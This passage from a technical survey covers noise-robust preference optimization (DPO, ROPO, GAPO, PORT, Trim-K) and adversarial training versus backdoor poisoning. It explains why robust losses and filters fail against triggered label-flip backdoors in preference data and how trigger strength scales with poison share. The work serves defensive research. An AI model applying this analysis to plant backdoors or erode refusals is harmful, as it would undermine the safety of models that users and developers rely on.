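$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon C.$$

When the loss is symmetric, the noise rescales it and adds a constant, so the same model has the lowest loss as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The loss $\sigma(-h)$ is symmetric, unlike the DPO loss.

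Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend this to error rates that depend on which of the two responses is better. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those pairs correctly but mislabel half of the rest. Swapping the order of the responses in randomly chosen pairs, along with their labels, leaves the reward model's task unchanged and makes errors equally likely whichever position holds the better response. The 0% and 50% error rates then act like a single rate of $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. They also prove that a reward function only has to rank responses correctly for the resulting policy to earn more true reward, on average, than the reference model.

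*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the symmetric loss $\sigma(-h)$ with the DPO loss, at a ratio of 14 to 1 in the main experiments. This changes which pairs get the most weight in training. If the model ranks a pair against its label with a margin of −3, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95, while ROPO gives it about 0.39. Between rounds of training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, then replaces some of them with new comparisons that use the model's own responses.

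The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained Mistral-7B model's responses. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compared them with responses from an older OpenAI model, and for TL;DR, a summarization dataset, with the dataset's preferred summaries.

| Method | UltraFeedback: no added flips | 20% | 40% | TL;DR: no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
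| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

Robust DPO did much worse here than on film reviews. Liang and colleagues suspect this is because it works properly only when $\varepsilon$ equals the true error rate. They show that conservative DPO is fully tolerant of noise only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where it stops at a margin of zero and learns nothing.

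The ROPO paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but in its own breakdown for UltraFeedback, the loss contributed more. With 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points and filtering added 1.7. On TL;DR, ROPO led by 16 points with no added flips, and the paper concludes from this that the dataset was already noisy. Some of that lead may instead come from the new comparisons, which the other methods didn't have.

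A symmetric loss also exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer one response, the ideal DPO policy assigns it a 60% chance of winning the comparison, but the ideal policy under $\sigma(-h)$ assigns it 100%. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the DPO loss partly to protect minority preferences.

### Weighting pairs and tokens

Other methods look for signs that a particular pair is unreliable. *Learning Where It Matters* introduces geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO), which makes a small temporary change to the policy's weights at each step, in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin. It then gives less influence to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. In the paper's tests, flipped pairs were overrepresented among these pairs.

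This method resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the model's weights, and only to grade the training pairs. It doesn't train the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

GAPO does better than SimPO on noisy data, but it's hard to tell whether it handles noise better or is better in general. After training on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B-Instruct won 27.8% of comparisons on a standard length-adjusted test with GAPO, 25.1% with SimPO (a DPO variant with no correction for noise), and 27.4% with Dr. DPO (which reweights each pair). Without the flips, it won 35.7% with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO. The noise therefore lowered GAPO's win rate slightly more than SimPO's, shrinking its lead from 3.6 points to 2.7.

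Its results stood out more when the errors had a pattern. In another experiment, with Pythia-2.8B, the researchers flipped labels to favour shorter responses. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO, while GAPO remained the most accurate method. A correction that helps with random errors can therefore reduce accuracy when the errors all favour the same kind of response.

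In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a single weight for the whole response pair is too coarse. A response that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital may still contain accurate phrases, and a flipped label affects all of them. In their analysis, the best weight for a token falls as the chance of a wrong label rises and as the token's influence on the gradient grows. Developers can't observe the chance of a wrong label, and measuring each token's influence takes a lot of computing power.

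PORT uses a signal that takes less computation. It ranks the probabilities that the model gives to all the tokens in a batch. Where the rejected response's token ranks much higher than the preferred response's token at the same position, PORT treats the label as suspect and reduces the weight there. Zhu and colleagues report that PORT does better on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm than methods that weight whole responses, under both of Im and Li's noise models.

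### Labels that an attacker chose to flip

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, replaces the assumption of random errors with an attacker who flips up to $K$ labels of their choice. The defender knows an upper limit on $K$ but not which labels are false, and has no clean data to check them against.

The defence relies on a property of log-linear policies, in which training adjusts the weights on fixed features of each prompt and response. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. A correctly labelled pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,v$ to the gradient, and flipping its label changes this to $\beta\,\sigma(h)\,v$. Because $\sigma(h) + \sigma(-h) = 1$, the flip changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned. The defender can therefore compute the size of this change for every pair before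 training. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest changes, and a softer version reduces their weight in training.

With $N$ pairs, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,s}{N-K},$$

where $s$ is the largest flip effect among the pairs that remain, and $B$ is the error that trimming itself causes when all the labels are correct. Take 10,000 pairs and 100 flips. If the 100 most influential pairs have a flip effect of 1 and the others at most 0.2, an attacker can shift the ordinary gradient by up to 0.01. Trimming reduces the attacker's share of the error to about 0.002. But the paper's general limit on $B$ is 0.012 in this case, which is more than the attack could have done without any defence. The general limit always exceeds the undefended damage, so trimming is worthwhile only if $B$ turns out to be much smaller than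 its limit, for example because the removed pairs would have pulled the model in different directions.

The paper's experiments on three public datasets are consistent with this. Hard trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the most influential pairs. The guarantees cover only log-linear policies, although the paper includes preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

Trimming may also reduce safety. A refusal and a detailed harmful answer are about as different as two responses to one prompt can be. If the features reflect this difference, Trim-K will remove some of the clearest training examples of refusal, whether or not an attacker has corrupted them.

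### A small error rate can hide a local majority

*RE-PO* lists both adversarial feedback and annotator mistakes as sources of label noise, but methods that correct random flips can't handle both in the same way. These methods need correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in every group of prompts the model can tell apart, not just in the dataset as a whole.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 500 contain a trigger, and an attacker has flipped the labels on all 500. The overall error rate is 5%, but it is 100% among prompts with the trigger and zero elsewhere. Let $q$ be the error rate within one group of similar prompts and $\varepsilon$ the rate that the developer assumes. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the average push towards the better response in that group is

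$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q) \ \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q)(1-2\varepsilon) \ \text{(conservative)}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{1-2q}{1-2\varepsilon} \ \text{(robust)}.$$

The corrections change the size of the push but not its direction, which depends only on whether $q$ is above one half. With the trigger present and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the three values are −0.50, −0.45 and −0.56, so robust DPO teaches the backdoor slightly faster than ordinary DPO. A symmetric loss does not help either, because $1-2q$ is negative and the model with the lowest loss ranks every triggered pair as the attacker wants.

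This fits the result from *PoisonBench*, in which robust DPO gave almost no protection against a backdoor.

Most labels in a subset of the data can be wrong even without an attacker. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4's response is better in 80% of the pairs, the annotator is wrong only 20% of the time, but wrong about every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better. Their theory excludes this case because it requires both error rates to be below one half. A model trained on such labels can learn to prefer GPT-4's style, and it would have no evidence that the response in that style is ever the worse one.

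In principle, filtering has a better chance than reweighting. Early in training, before the model has learned the trigger, the poisoned pairs contradict everything else in the data about harmful requests, so their loss should be high. ROPO discards 20% of the pairs, which is more than enough to cover 500 poisoned pairs out of 10,000. But a consistent trigger is easy to learn (Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned one from 212 examples), and once the model has learned it, the poisoned pairs have a low loss and look clean. A filter that first runs after a full pass over the data may be too late. Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on random flips, which take longer to fit than a consistent trigger.

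Trim-K doesn't depend on a majority of correct labels, but its guarantee is weak for triggers too. The limit on how far the final policy can move is calculated by dividing the gradient error by the smallest curvature of the loss, and the curvature is low in any direction that few training pairs provide information about. A trigger that appears in 1% of the pairs creates such a direction. An attack can therefore have little effect on the average gradient and still greatly change the model's behaviour on the rare prompts that contain the trigger.

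### The dispute over label smoothing in image classifiers

The experiments on these methods mostly measured ordinary performance. Chowdhury and colleagues reported sentiment scores and win rates, Liang and colleagues reported win rates, and the GAPO experiments measured instruction following, reasoning and ranking accuracy. A model could do well on all of these measures and still be easy to jailbreak.

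An older debate about image classifiers gives indirect evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) trained classifiers on three standard image datasets with several forms of label smoothing and tested them against four then-standard attacks. They reported that smoothing generally made the classifiers more robust without requiring more compute for training. They attributed this to smoothing penalizing large gaps between the scores of different classes, which discourages overconfident predictions.

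A year later, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found that stronger attacks removed nearly all the benefit of label smoothing. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with heavy smoothing and compared it with an adversarially trained network. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

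| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| One large step | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| 20 small steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Restarts aimed at different classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Automatic step sizes | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Restarts from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |

Smoothing looks better than adversarial training against the two simplest attacks, but a twenty-step attack did less damage to the smoothed network than a single-step attack. A more thorough search should find at least as many adversarial images, so the twenty-step search was probably failing.

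This happens because smoothing puts the minimum of the loss at a finite margin, as it does at 1.39 in conservative DPO. With ten classes and the level of smoothing in this experiment, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct class leads by $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75. The attacks follow the slope of the scores to find a change to the image that reverses the classification. Smoothing compresses the scores into a narrow range, where the slope often fails to lead the attacks to the adversarial images that still exist nearby. A small margin isn't evidence of robustness or fragility, because dividing every score by ten would shrink all the margins without changing any classification.

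This doesn't refute everything in Goibert and Dohmatob's paper. They also studied a toy problem with a linear classifier, where a formula gives the exact accuracy under the worst possible attack. Their main variant of smoothing was more accurate under that attack than the classifier that is best on ordinary inputs. Fu and colleagues tested only standard smoothing. Still, Goibert and Dohmatob's large gains on real images came mostly from tests with weak attacks.

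Tests of conservative DPO against jailbreaks could be misleading in the same way. Some automated jailbreak methods also follow a model's gradients, so a change in the loss might hinder them without removing the weakness. Fu and colleagues found that adversarial images made for an ordinary network also fooled one trained with label smoothing. The equivalent check would be to take jailbreaks that work on a model trained with ordinary DPO and try them on one trained with conservative DPO.

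### Clean DPO can raise or lower jailbreak resistance

Available results conflict on whether ordinary DPO makes models more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. An experimenter needs to know this before measuring the effect of a noise-tolerant loss.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 openly available models with at most 5 billion parameters against 12 jailbreak methods. In most cases, models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts also trained with DPO. Even without a jailbreak, more than a third of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the harmful requests.

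Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, found that DPO reduced attack success by 10% to 30% on topics and attack styles absent from the training data. They further trained four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all of which had already been through DPO, on about 2,000 preference pairs. The prompts were harmful requests, many of them wrapped in known jailbreaks. In each pair, the rejected response was the model's own harmful answer, and the preferred response was a safe one from another model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters cost $3.

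The training data is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used DPO only on examples of resisting harmful requests. Wang and colleagues compared models whose developers had chosen preference data for other purposes, often to make the model more helpful. Yoon and colleagues' ten harmless pairs show how easily such data can weaken refusals. Model size and other differences between the released models could also contribute, since Wang and colleagues did not train matched versions themselves.

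Whether DPO makes jailbreaks easier or harder therefore depends on the preference data, and the corrections change how far training moves the model. With uniform errors and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the initial gradient is 0.6 times that of ordinary DPO for conservative DPO and 1.67 times for robust DPO. If the data erodes refusals, conservative DPO may look like a defence against jailbreaks only because it trains the model less. On Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' data, which makes jailbreaks harder, it would look like a hazard for the same reason. A fair comparison would include both kinds of data and match the models on how far they have moved from the reference model.

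How much the conservative limit matters depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a margin of 1.39 lets the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer grow by a factor of about a million, so the limit hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 16, so if a jailbreak in the training data had made the harmful answer 99 times as likely as the refusal, the harmful answer would still be about six times as likely when the loss reached its minimum.

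Methods that judge each label by whether the model agrees with it risk treating correct labels as wrong. In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' pairs, the model wrote the rejected response itself, so that response's tokens will tend to have high probabilities, which PORT treats as a sign of a wrong label. ROPO measures agreement relative to the reference model, so it doesn't have this bias at the start of training. But if a few hundred refusal pairs are part of a large dataset that otherwise rewards compliance, their loss may stay high, and its filter may discard them as errors. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had similar trouble learning to prefer refusals.

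ROPO's replacement step could make this worse. When it discards a pair, it samples new responses to the same prompt from the model and builds a comparison that prefers one of the original responses to a new one. If the prompt is a harmful request and the model refuses it, the new comparison trains the model away from its own refusal. Yoon and colleagues' attack also used refusals as the rejected responses. Before running any jailbreaks, an experimenter could check for this by counting how many of the comparisons ROPO adds have a refusal as the rejected response.

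## Adversarial training and backdoors in image classifiers

Since at least 2020, researchers have studied the reverse question of whether defending a model against adversarial inputs changes the damage from corrupted training data. Most of that work uses image classifiers, which learn from class labels instead of preferences. Several experiments measured both kinds of robustness on the same model, which is rare for language models. The first prominent result was that adversarial training makes backdoors more effective. Later experiments found the opposite, and the differences between the experiments help explain when one defence interferes with the other.

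### Training on the worst nearby image

For an image classifier, adversarial training alters each training image to raise the loss as much as possible, within a limit, and then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on the altered images. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

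Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and $B(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions that the developer allows. This set usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_i$ by at most a small amount, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finding the exact image in the set with the highest loss is too hard, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in several small steps that raise the loss and brings it back within the limit after each step.

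Adversarial training covers only the changes in $B(x_i)$, so it may not teach a classifier to ignore a backdoor trigger, even though the trigger is also a change to an image. It also doesn't check the training data for tampering. If an attacker has pasted a patch onto many images of one class, the classifier trains on those images too, and the patch may become more useful to it once other clues are unreliable.

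### Backdoors became stronger

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They pasted a small patch into the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and kept the correct labels. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is half of the target class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so half of one class is only about 0.05% of the images. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy under a PGD attack, and how often the patch made the network assign other images to the target class.

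| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more effective on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the effect was even larger when fewer images were poisoned, with the backdoor's success rate rising from 15.2% to 88.9% at 1% poisoning. One method of training networks for provable robustness also raised the success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

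These comparisons include only networks trained on poisoned data, whereas a full test for an interaction would also compare networks trained on clean data. That omission probably matters little here, because nothing in clean images would teach a network to associate a corner patch with one particular class.

The size of the effect depended on the network's design. Weng and colleagues also tested denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal representation of an image. On MNIST, adversarial training raised backdoor success only from 9.6% to 20.8% in networks with these layers. On CIFAR-10, adding the layers without adversarial training raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% but gave no protection against adversarial images.

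### A trade-off or a change of features?

Weng and colleagues attribute their result to the features each network uses. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint pixel patterns that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to erase. Adversarial training pushes a network towards larger, more visible features, and a patch that appears only in the target class is such a feature. Maps of which pixels most affected each network's predictions supported this explanation.

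The correct labels probably matter as well. A frog with a patch in the corner still looks like a frog, so an ordinary network can classify it without using the patch. Under adversarial training, the network keeps misclassifying many frogs because the attack removes some of the evidence. It can then reliably lower the loss by using a patch that survives the attack.

A trigger patch need not be conspicuous to people for adversarial training to make it more effective. One trigger set the blue values to zero in a small region, which Weng and colleagues describe as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This is probably because removing the blue usually changes a pixel by far more than 8 out of 255, which is too much for the training attack to undo.

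*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng et al., 2020) describes its finding as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer thought the paper was worth accepting but recommended a narrower claim, that adversarially robust networks use different features from ordinary ones and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label.

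If the trade-off were general, any method that made a classifier more robust to adversarial images would also make it easier to backdoor. If the cause is a change of features, a different trigger or kind of adversarial training could reverse the result. The results with denoising layers support this narrower claim, but the broader one persists. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still sums up the experimental work as showing that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors.

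### A trigger that the training attack can reproduce

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, got the opposite result on MNIST. They poisoned images by adding an X in the corner as the trigger and giving the images wrong labels. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same limit they used in adversarial training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked every time after ordinary training and essentially never after adversarial training. Even with 30% poisoned, it worked only 5% of the time after adversarial training.

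The min-max objective explains why adversarial training can prevent the backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants every image with an X to be classified as a 0. Adding the X to a clean image of a 7 is one of the changes the training attack can make, and the network is trained to classify the result as a 7. The poisoned examples train it to classify images with an X as 0s, and it cannot do both. Because there are many more clean images than poisoned ones, the network reaches a lower training loss by ignoring the poisoned labels.

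In their measurements, the adversarially trained network got 2% of its training labels wrong without poison, and 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% wrong at poisoning rates of 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The increase almost exactly matches the share of poisoned examples, so the network must not have fit nearly all of them. Its error on clean test images was 3% at the first three rates and 6% at the highest. Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained network, by contrast, still memorized most of its random wrong labels. Scattered errors don't contradict the clean images around them as systematically as a shared trigger does.

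This argument also gives a limit on any backdoor whose trigger always stays within the training limit. If $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger added and $t$ is the target class, then for images whose correct class $y$ is not $t$,

$$\Pr\big[f(T(x)) = t\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in B(x)\big].$$

Whenever the trigger works, the triggered image is an adversarial image, so the backdoor cannot succeed more often than the best adversarial attack. Manoj and Blum's network had a 9% error rate under attack, so a backdoor could rarely succeed.

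The same inequality applies to Weng and colleagues' patches. Their robust MNIST network misclassified 6.6% of images under attack, yet the patch succeeded on 67.2%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 51.1% and 99.9%. Unless the PGD attack missed many adversarial images, the patches must have changed the images by more than the training attack could. The inequality doesn't show whether this was also true on ImageNet, because the error under attack, 81.6%, was higher than the backdoor's success rate.

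Manoj and Blum also prove that a developer who trains adversarially on enough data will either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or be able to tell that the data is corrupt because the training loss stays too high. The result requires that the developer know which changes a trigger might make and that the correct classifier be unaffected by them. In their experiment, the error rate under attack on the training data rose from 9% without poison to 13% at a 5% poisoning rate and 41% at 30%. A developer would have to know roughly what error rate to expect from clean data to notice the smaller rise.

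### Room to memorize a trigger

Manoj and Blum trace backdoors to excess capacity, meaning a model's ability to learn something extra without changing its behaviour on natural inputs. They measure it by counting separate sets of unnatural inputs to which the model could give any combination of labels while still classifying natural inputs correctly. For a linear classifier with $d$ input values, trained on data that vary in only $s$ directions, this number is at least $d - s$. If digit images varied in only 50 of 784 directions, it would be at least 734. An attacker could use one of the unused directions as a trigger, because the classifier's weight on it doesn't affect any natural image.

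They prove that a perfect backdoor, one that leaves behaviour on natural inputs unchanged, is possible exactly when some allowed trigger can put the triggered images in such a set. When it is possible, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' results for language models.

Adversarial training uses up some of this spare capacity, since it fixes the labels of unnatural images that lie close to natural ones. It leaves more distant images free, which is where Weng and colleagues' patches probably were. (Manoj and Blum's theorem assumes wrong labels, so applying it to those patches is an extrapolation.)

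Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible but doesn't say how strong the trigger has to be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out for a very small model trained on two clusters of data, with wrong labels on the poisoned examples. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of one class and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger. To keep the attack equally successful as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker needs

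$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}.$$

An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do. In the second case, doubling the trigger's strength reduces the poison needed to a sixteenth. Adversarial training with a larger perturbation limit may force an attacker to use a stronger, more visible trigger, but that trigger also needs less poison. Seddik and Seddik analysed ordinary training, so it is unclear whether these rates hold under adversarial training.

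### Different perturbations stop different triggers

Gao and colleagues tested whether Weng and colleagues' result depends on how the attack used in adversarial training may alter an image. They first used the usual limit on changes to pixel values, training on CIFAR-10 with a correctly labelled checkerboard patch on 0.5% of the images. As they raised the limit to 12 out of 255, the backdoor grew stronger until it worked every time, as Weng and colleagues would have predicted. At 16 out of 255, its success rate dropped close to zero.

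This reversal came with a large drop in accuracy, to about 70%. Gao and colleagues also used a tenth of Weng and colleagues' poisoning rate, and heavier poisoning might have preserved the backdoor. A high-contrast checkerboard changes pixels by far more than 16, so the training attack still could not reproduce or remove it. The backdoor may have failed because such a strong attack makes small details, including the patch, too unreliable for the network to use.

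Spatial adversarial training, in which the attack slightly moves the pixels instead of changing their values, worked much better. It reduced the patch's success rate to 3.03% while keeping accuracy at 84.21%. Moving the pixels at random, by an amount that lowered accuracy about as much, left the backdoor working 45% of the time, so much of the benefit came from searching for the worst distortion.

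Gao and colleagues suspect that the defence distorts the trigger on the poisoned images, so the network rarely trains on the intact pattern and has less opportunity to learn it. For Manoj and Blum, the defence worked by adding the trigger to clean images. That is probably not how it works here, because moving the pixels of a clean image can't easily produce a checkerboard.

The same method did poorly against a trigger that blended a faint cartoon picture into the whole image. That trigger still worked about 80% of the time. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255 cut its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Small changes across the whole image can disrupt a faint pattern but not a bold patch. Bending the image can ruin a patch while leaving a large picture recognizable.

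A defender usually doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation. Against seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, most of which used wrong labels, the combined method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average attack success rate fell to 5.46%, but one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time and accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points.

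These figures show a defence against backdoors, but it may not also protect against adversarial images. Gao and colleagues reported accuracy and backdoor success, but did not test how well the networks resisted adversarial images. Their combined method allowed pixel changes of only 2 out of 255, a quarter of the common limit, so it probably gives weaker protection against the usual attacks. They also tried to design poison to beat adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization problem, so a more capable attacker might do better.

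### Training against the poison itself

Adversarial training normally prepares a network for altered test images. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to prepare a network for altered training images. The paper focuses mainly on targeted poisoning, in which an attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the trained network misclassifies one chosen image, without a trigger.

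One defense simulates a small poisoning attack in every training batch. It randomly splits the images into two groups, treats one group as targets, and alters the other so that training on it would make the network misclassify the targets. It then trains the network on both groups with their original labels, to teach it to classify images correctly despite the poisoning.

A strong attack succeeded in 90% of trials on an undefended network, but in none of 20 trials on a network defended by the method. In another test, every attack succeeded on the undefended network, which had an accuracy of 92.0%. The method let 10% of attacks succeed with an accuracy of 88.6%, while ordinary adversarial training let 5% succeed but had an accuracy of only 77.8%. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore protect well against one form of correctly labelled poison, even though it made Weng and colleagues'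 patches more effective. Two methods that filter out suspicious images stopped every attack in the same test with almost no loss of accuracy, although Geiping and colleagues chose a setting that favours filters.

Backdoors that used patches were harder to prevent. Geiping and colleagues put a small patch of either random noise or a browser logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then tried several kinds of patches in adversarial training as a defense.

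| Practice patches used in training | Success of noise trigger | Success of logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Patches optimized to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% |

Training on noise helped much more against noise than against the logo, while training on pieces of other images helped against both. Training on optimized patches had almost no effect, although it took about six hours instead of 17 minutes. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the worst patch. In Gao and colleagues' spatial training, searching for the worst distortion worked clearly better than distorting images at random, so the effectiveness of a min-max method depends on how well it finds the worst case.

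### Poison that lowers accuracy for everyone

Adversarial training has its clearest guarantee against delusive poisoning, in which an attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training images to make the classifier inaccurate on ordinary images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that if the attacker moves each image by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, then for any classifier $f$,

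$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D}).$$

The left side is the average loss on the original data $D$. The right side is the average worst-case loss on the poisoned data $\hat D$ when the training attack may also move images by up to $\epsilon$. The inequality holds because each original image lies within $\epsilon$ of its poisoned version, so a classifier that does well on everything near the poisoned images must also do well on the originals.

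Tao and colleagues applied six such attacks to CIFAR-10. Networks with ordinary training then reached accuracies between 9% and 61%, compared with 95% on clean data. Adversarial training raised accuracy to between 83% and 87%, about what it achieves on clean data. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped.

This guarantee doesn't cover backdoors, because the loss is measured on the original data, which doesn't include images with a trigger. It also doesn't apply if the attacker changes the images by more than the developer's limit, as the patches probably did.

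Another experiment by Tao and colleagues comes close to testing what a suitable perturbation can do. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, where either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Ordinary networks used only the digit, and when the digits were randomized, accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training that allowed small changes anywhere in the image raised this only to 52%. When the training attack could rewrite the digit completely but not change the photograph, accuracy reached 91%. The digit acted like a backdoor trigger, an easy clue that the network used instead of the photograph, and the network stopped relying on it only when the training attack could destroy it.

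### What decides whether adversarial training helps

The results are consistent with each other if two conditions matter most: whether the attack used in adversarial training can reproduce the trigger on clean images or disrupt it on poisoned ones, and whether the poisoned images have correct labels. This is an inference from experiments with different datasets, networks and poisoning rates, none of which varied both conditions systematically.

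| Experiment | Labels on the poison | Trigger | Changes allowed in training | Backdoor success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small patch | Small changes to pixel values | 64% → 100% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Wrong | Faint X in a corner | Pixel changes as large as the X | 100% → 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Small patch | Moved pixels and small value changes | 100% → 3% |
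| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small logo | Pieces of other images | 80% → 26% |

When the attack used in adversarial training can reproduce or spoil the trigger, the training weakens the backdoor whether the labels are right or wrong. When it can't, the labels determine how much the training can strengthen the backdoor. Wrong labels strongly push an ordinarily trained network to learn the trigger, since nothing else in the image explains them. In Weng and colleagues' tests, patches with wrong labels already succeeded at least 98% of the time after ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly make them more effective. Correctly labelled patches start from a much lower success rate, which leaves room for an increase.

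Some backdoor triggers are whole photographs rather than small changes to an image. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds natural photographs of an unrelated subject to the training data and labels them as one of the classes. Berta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way at three levels of adversarial robustness. At every level, the backdoor worked about as often as the network classified ordinary images correctly, while clean networks assigned the same photographs to the target class only at chance rate. The perturbations used in adversarial training could not turn a clean image into one of these photographs or disguise the photographs, so they could not interfere with the backdoor.

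Formal guarantees have the same restriction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies predictions against every attack within limits the defender sets on the number of corrupted training examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the changes to test images. The guarantee does not cover triggers that exceed those limits.

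### Adversarial training can create a trigger by itself

A weak training attack can cause a similar problem even if nobody has poisoned the data. Fast adversarial training saves computing power by finding each altered image in a single step. Networks trained this way sometimes undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which they suddenly lose resistance to every attack except the one used in training. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that, after catastrophic overfitting, classified 77% of images correctly under the single-step attack but none under ten-step PGD.

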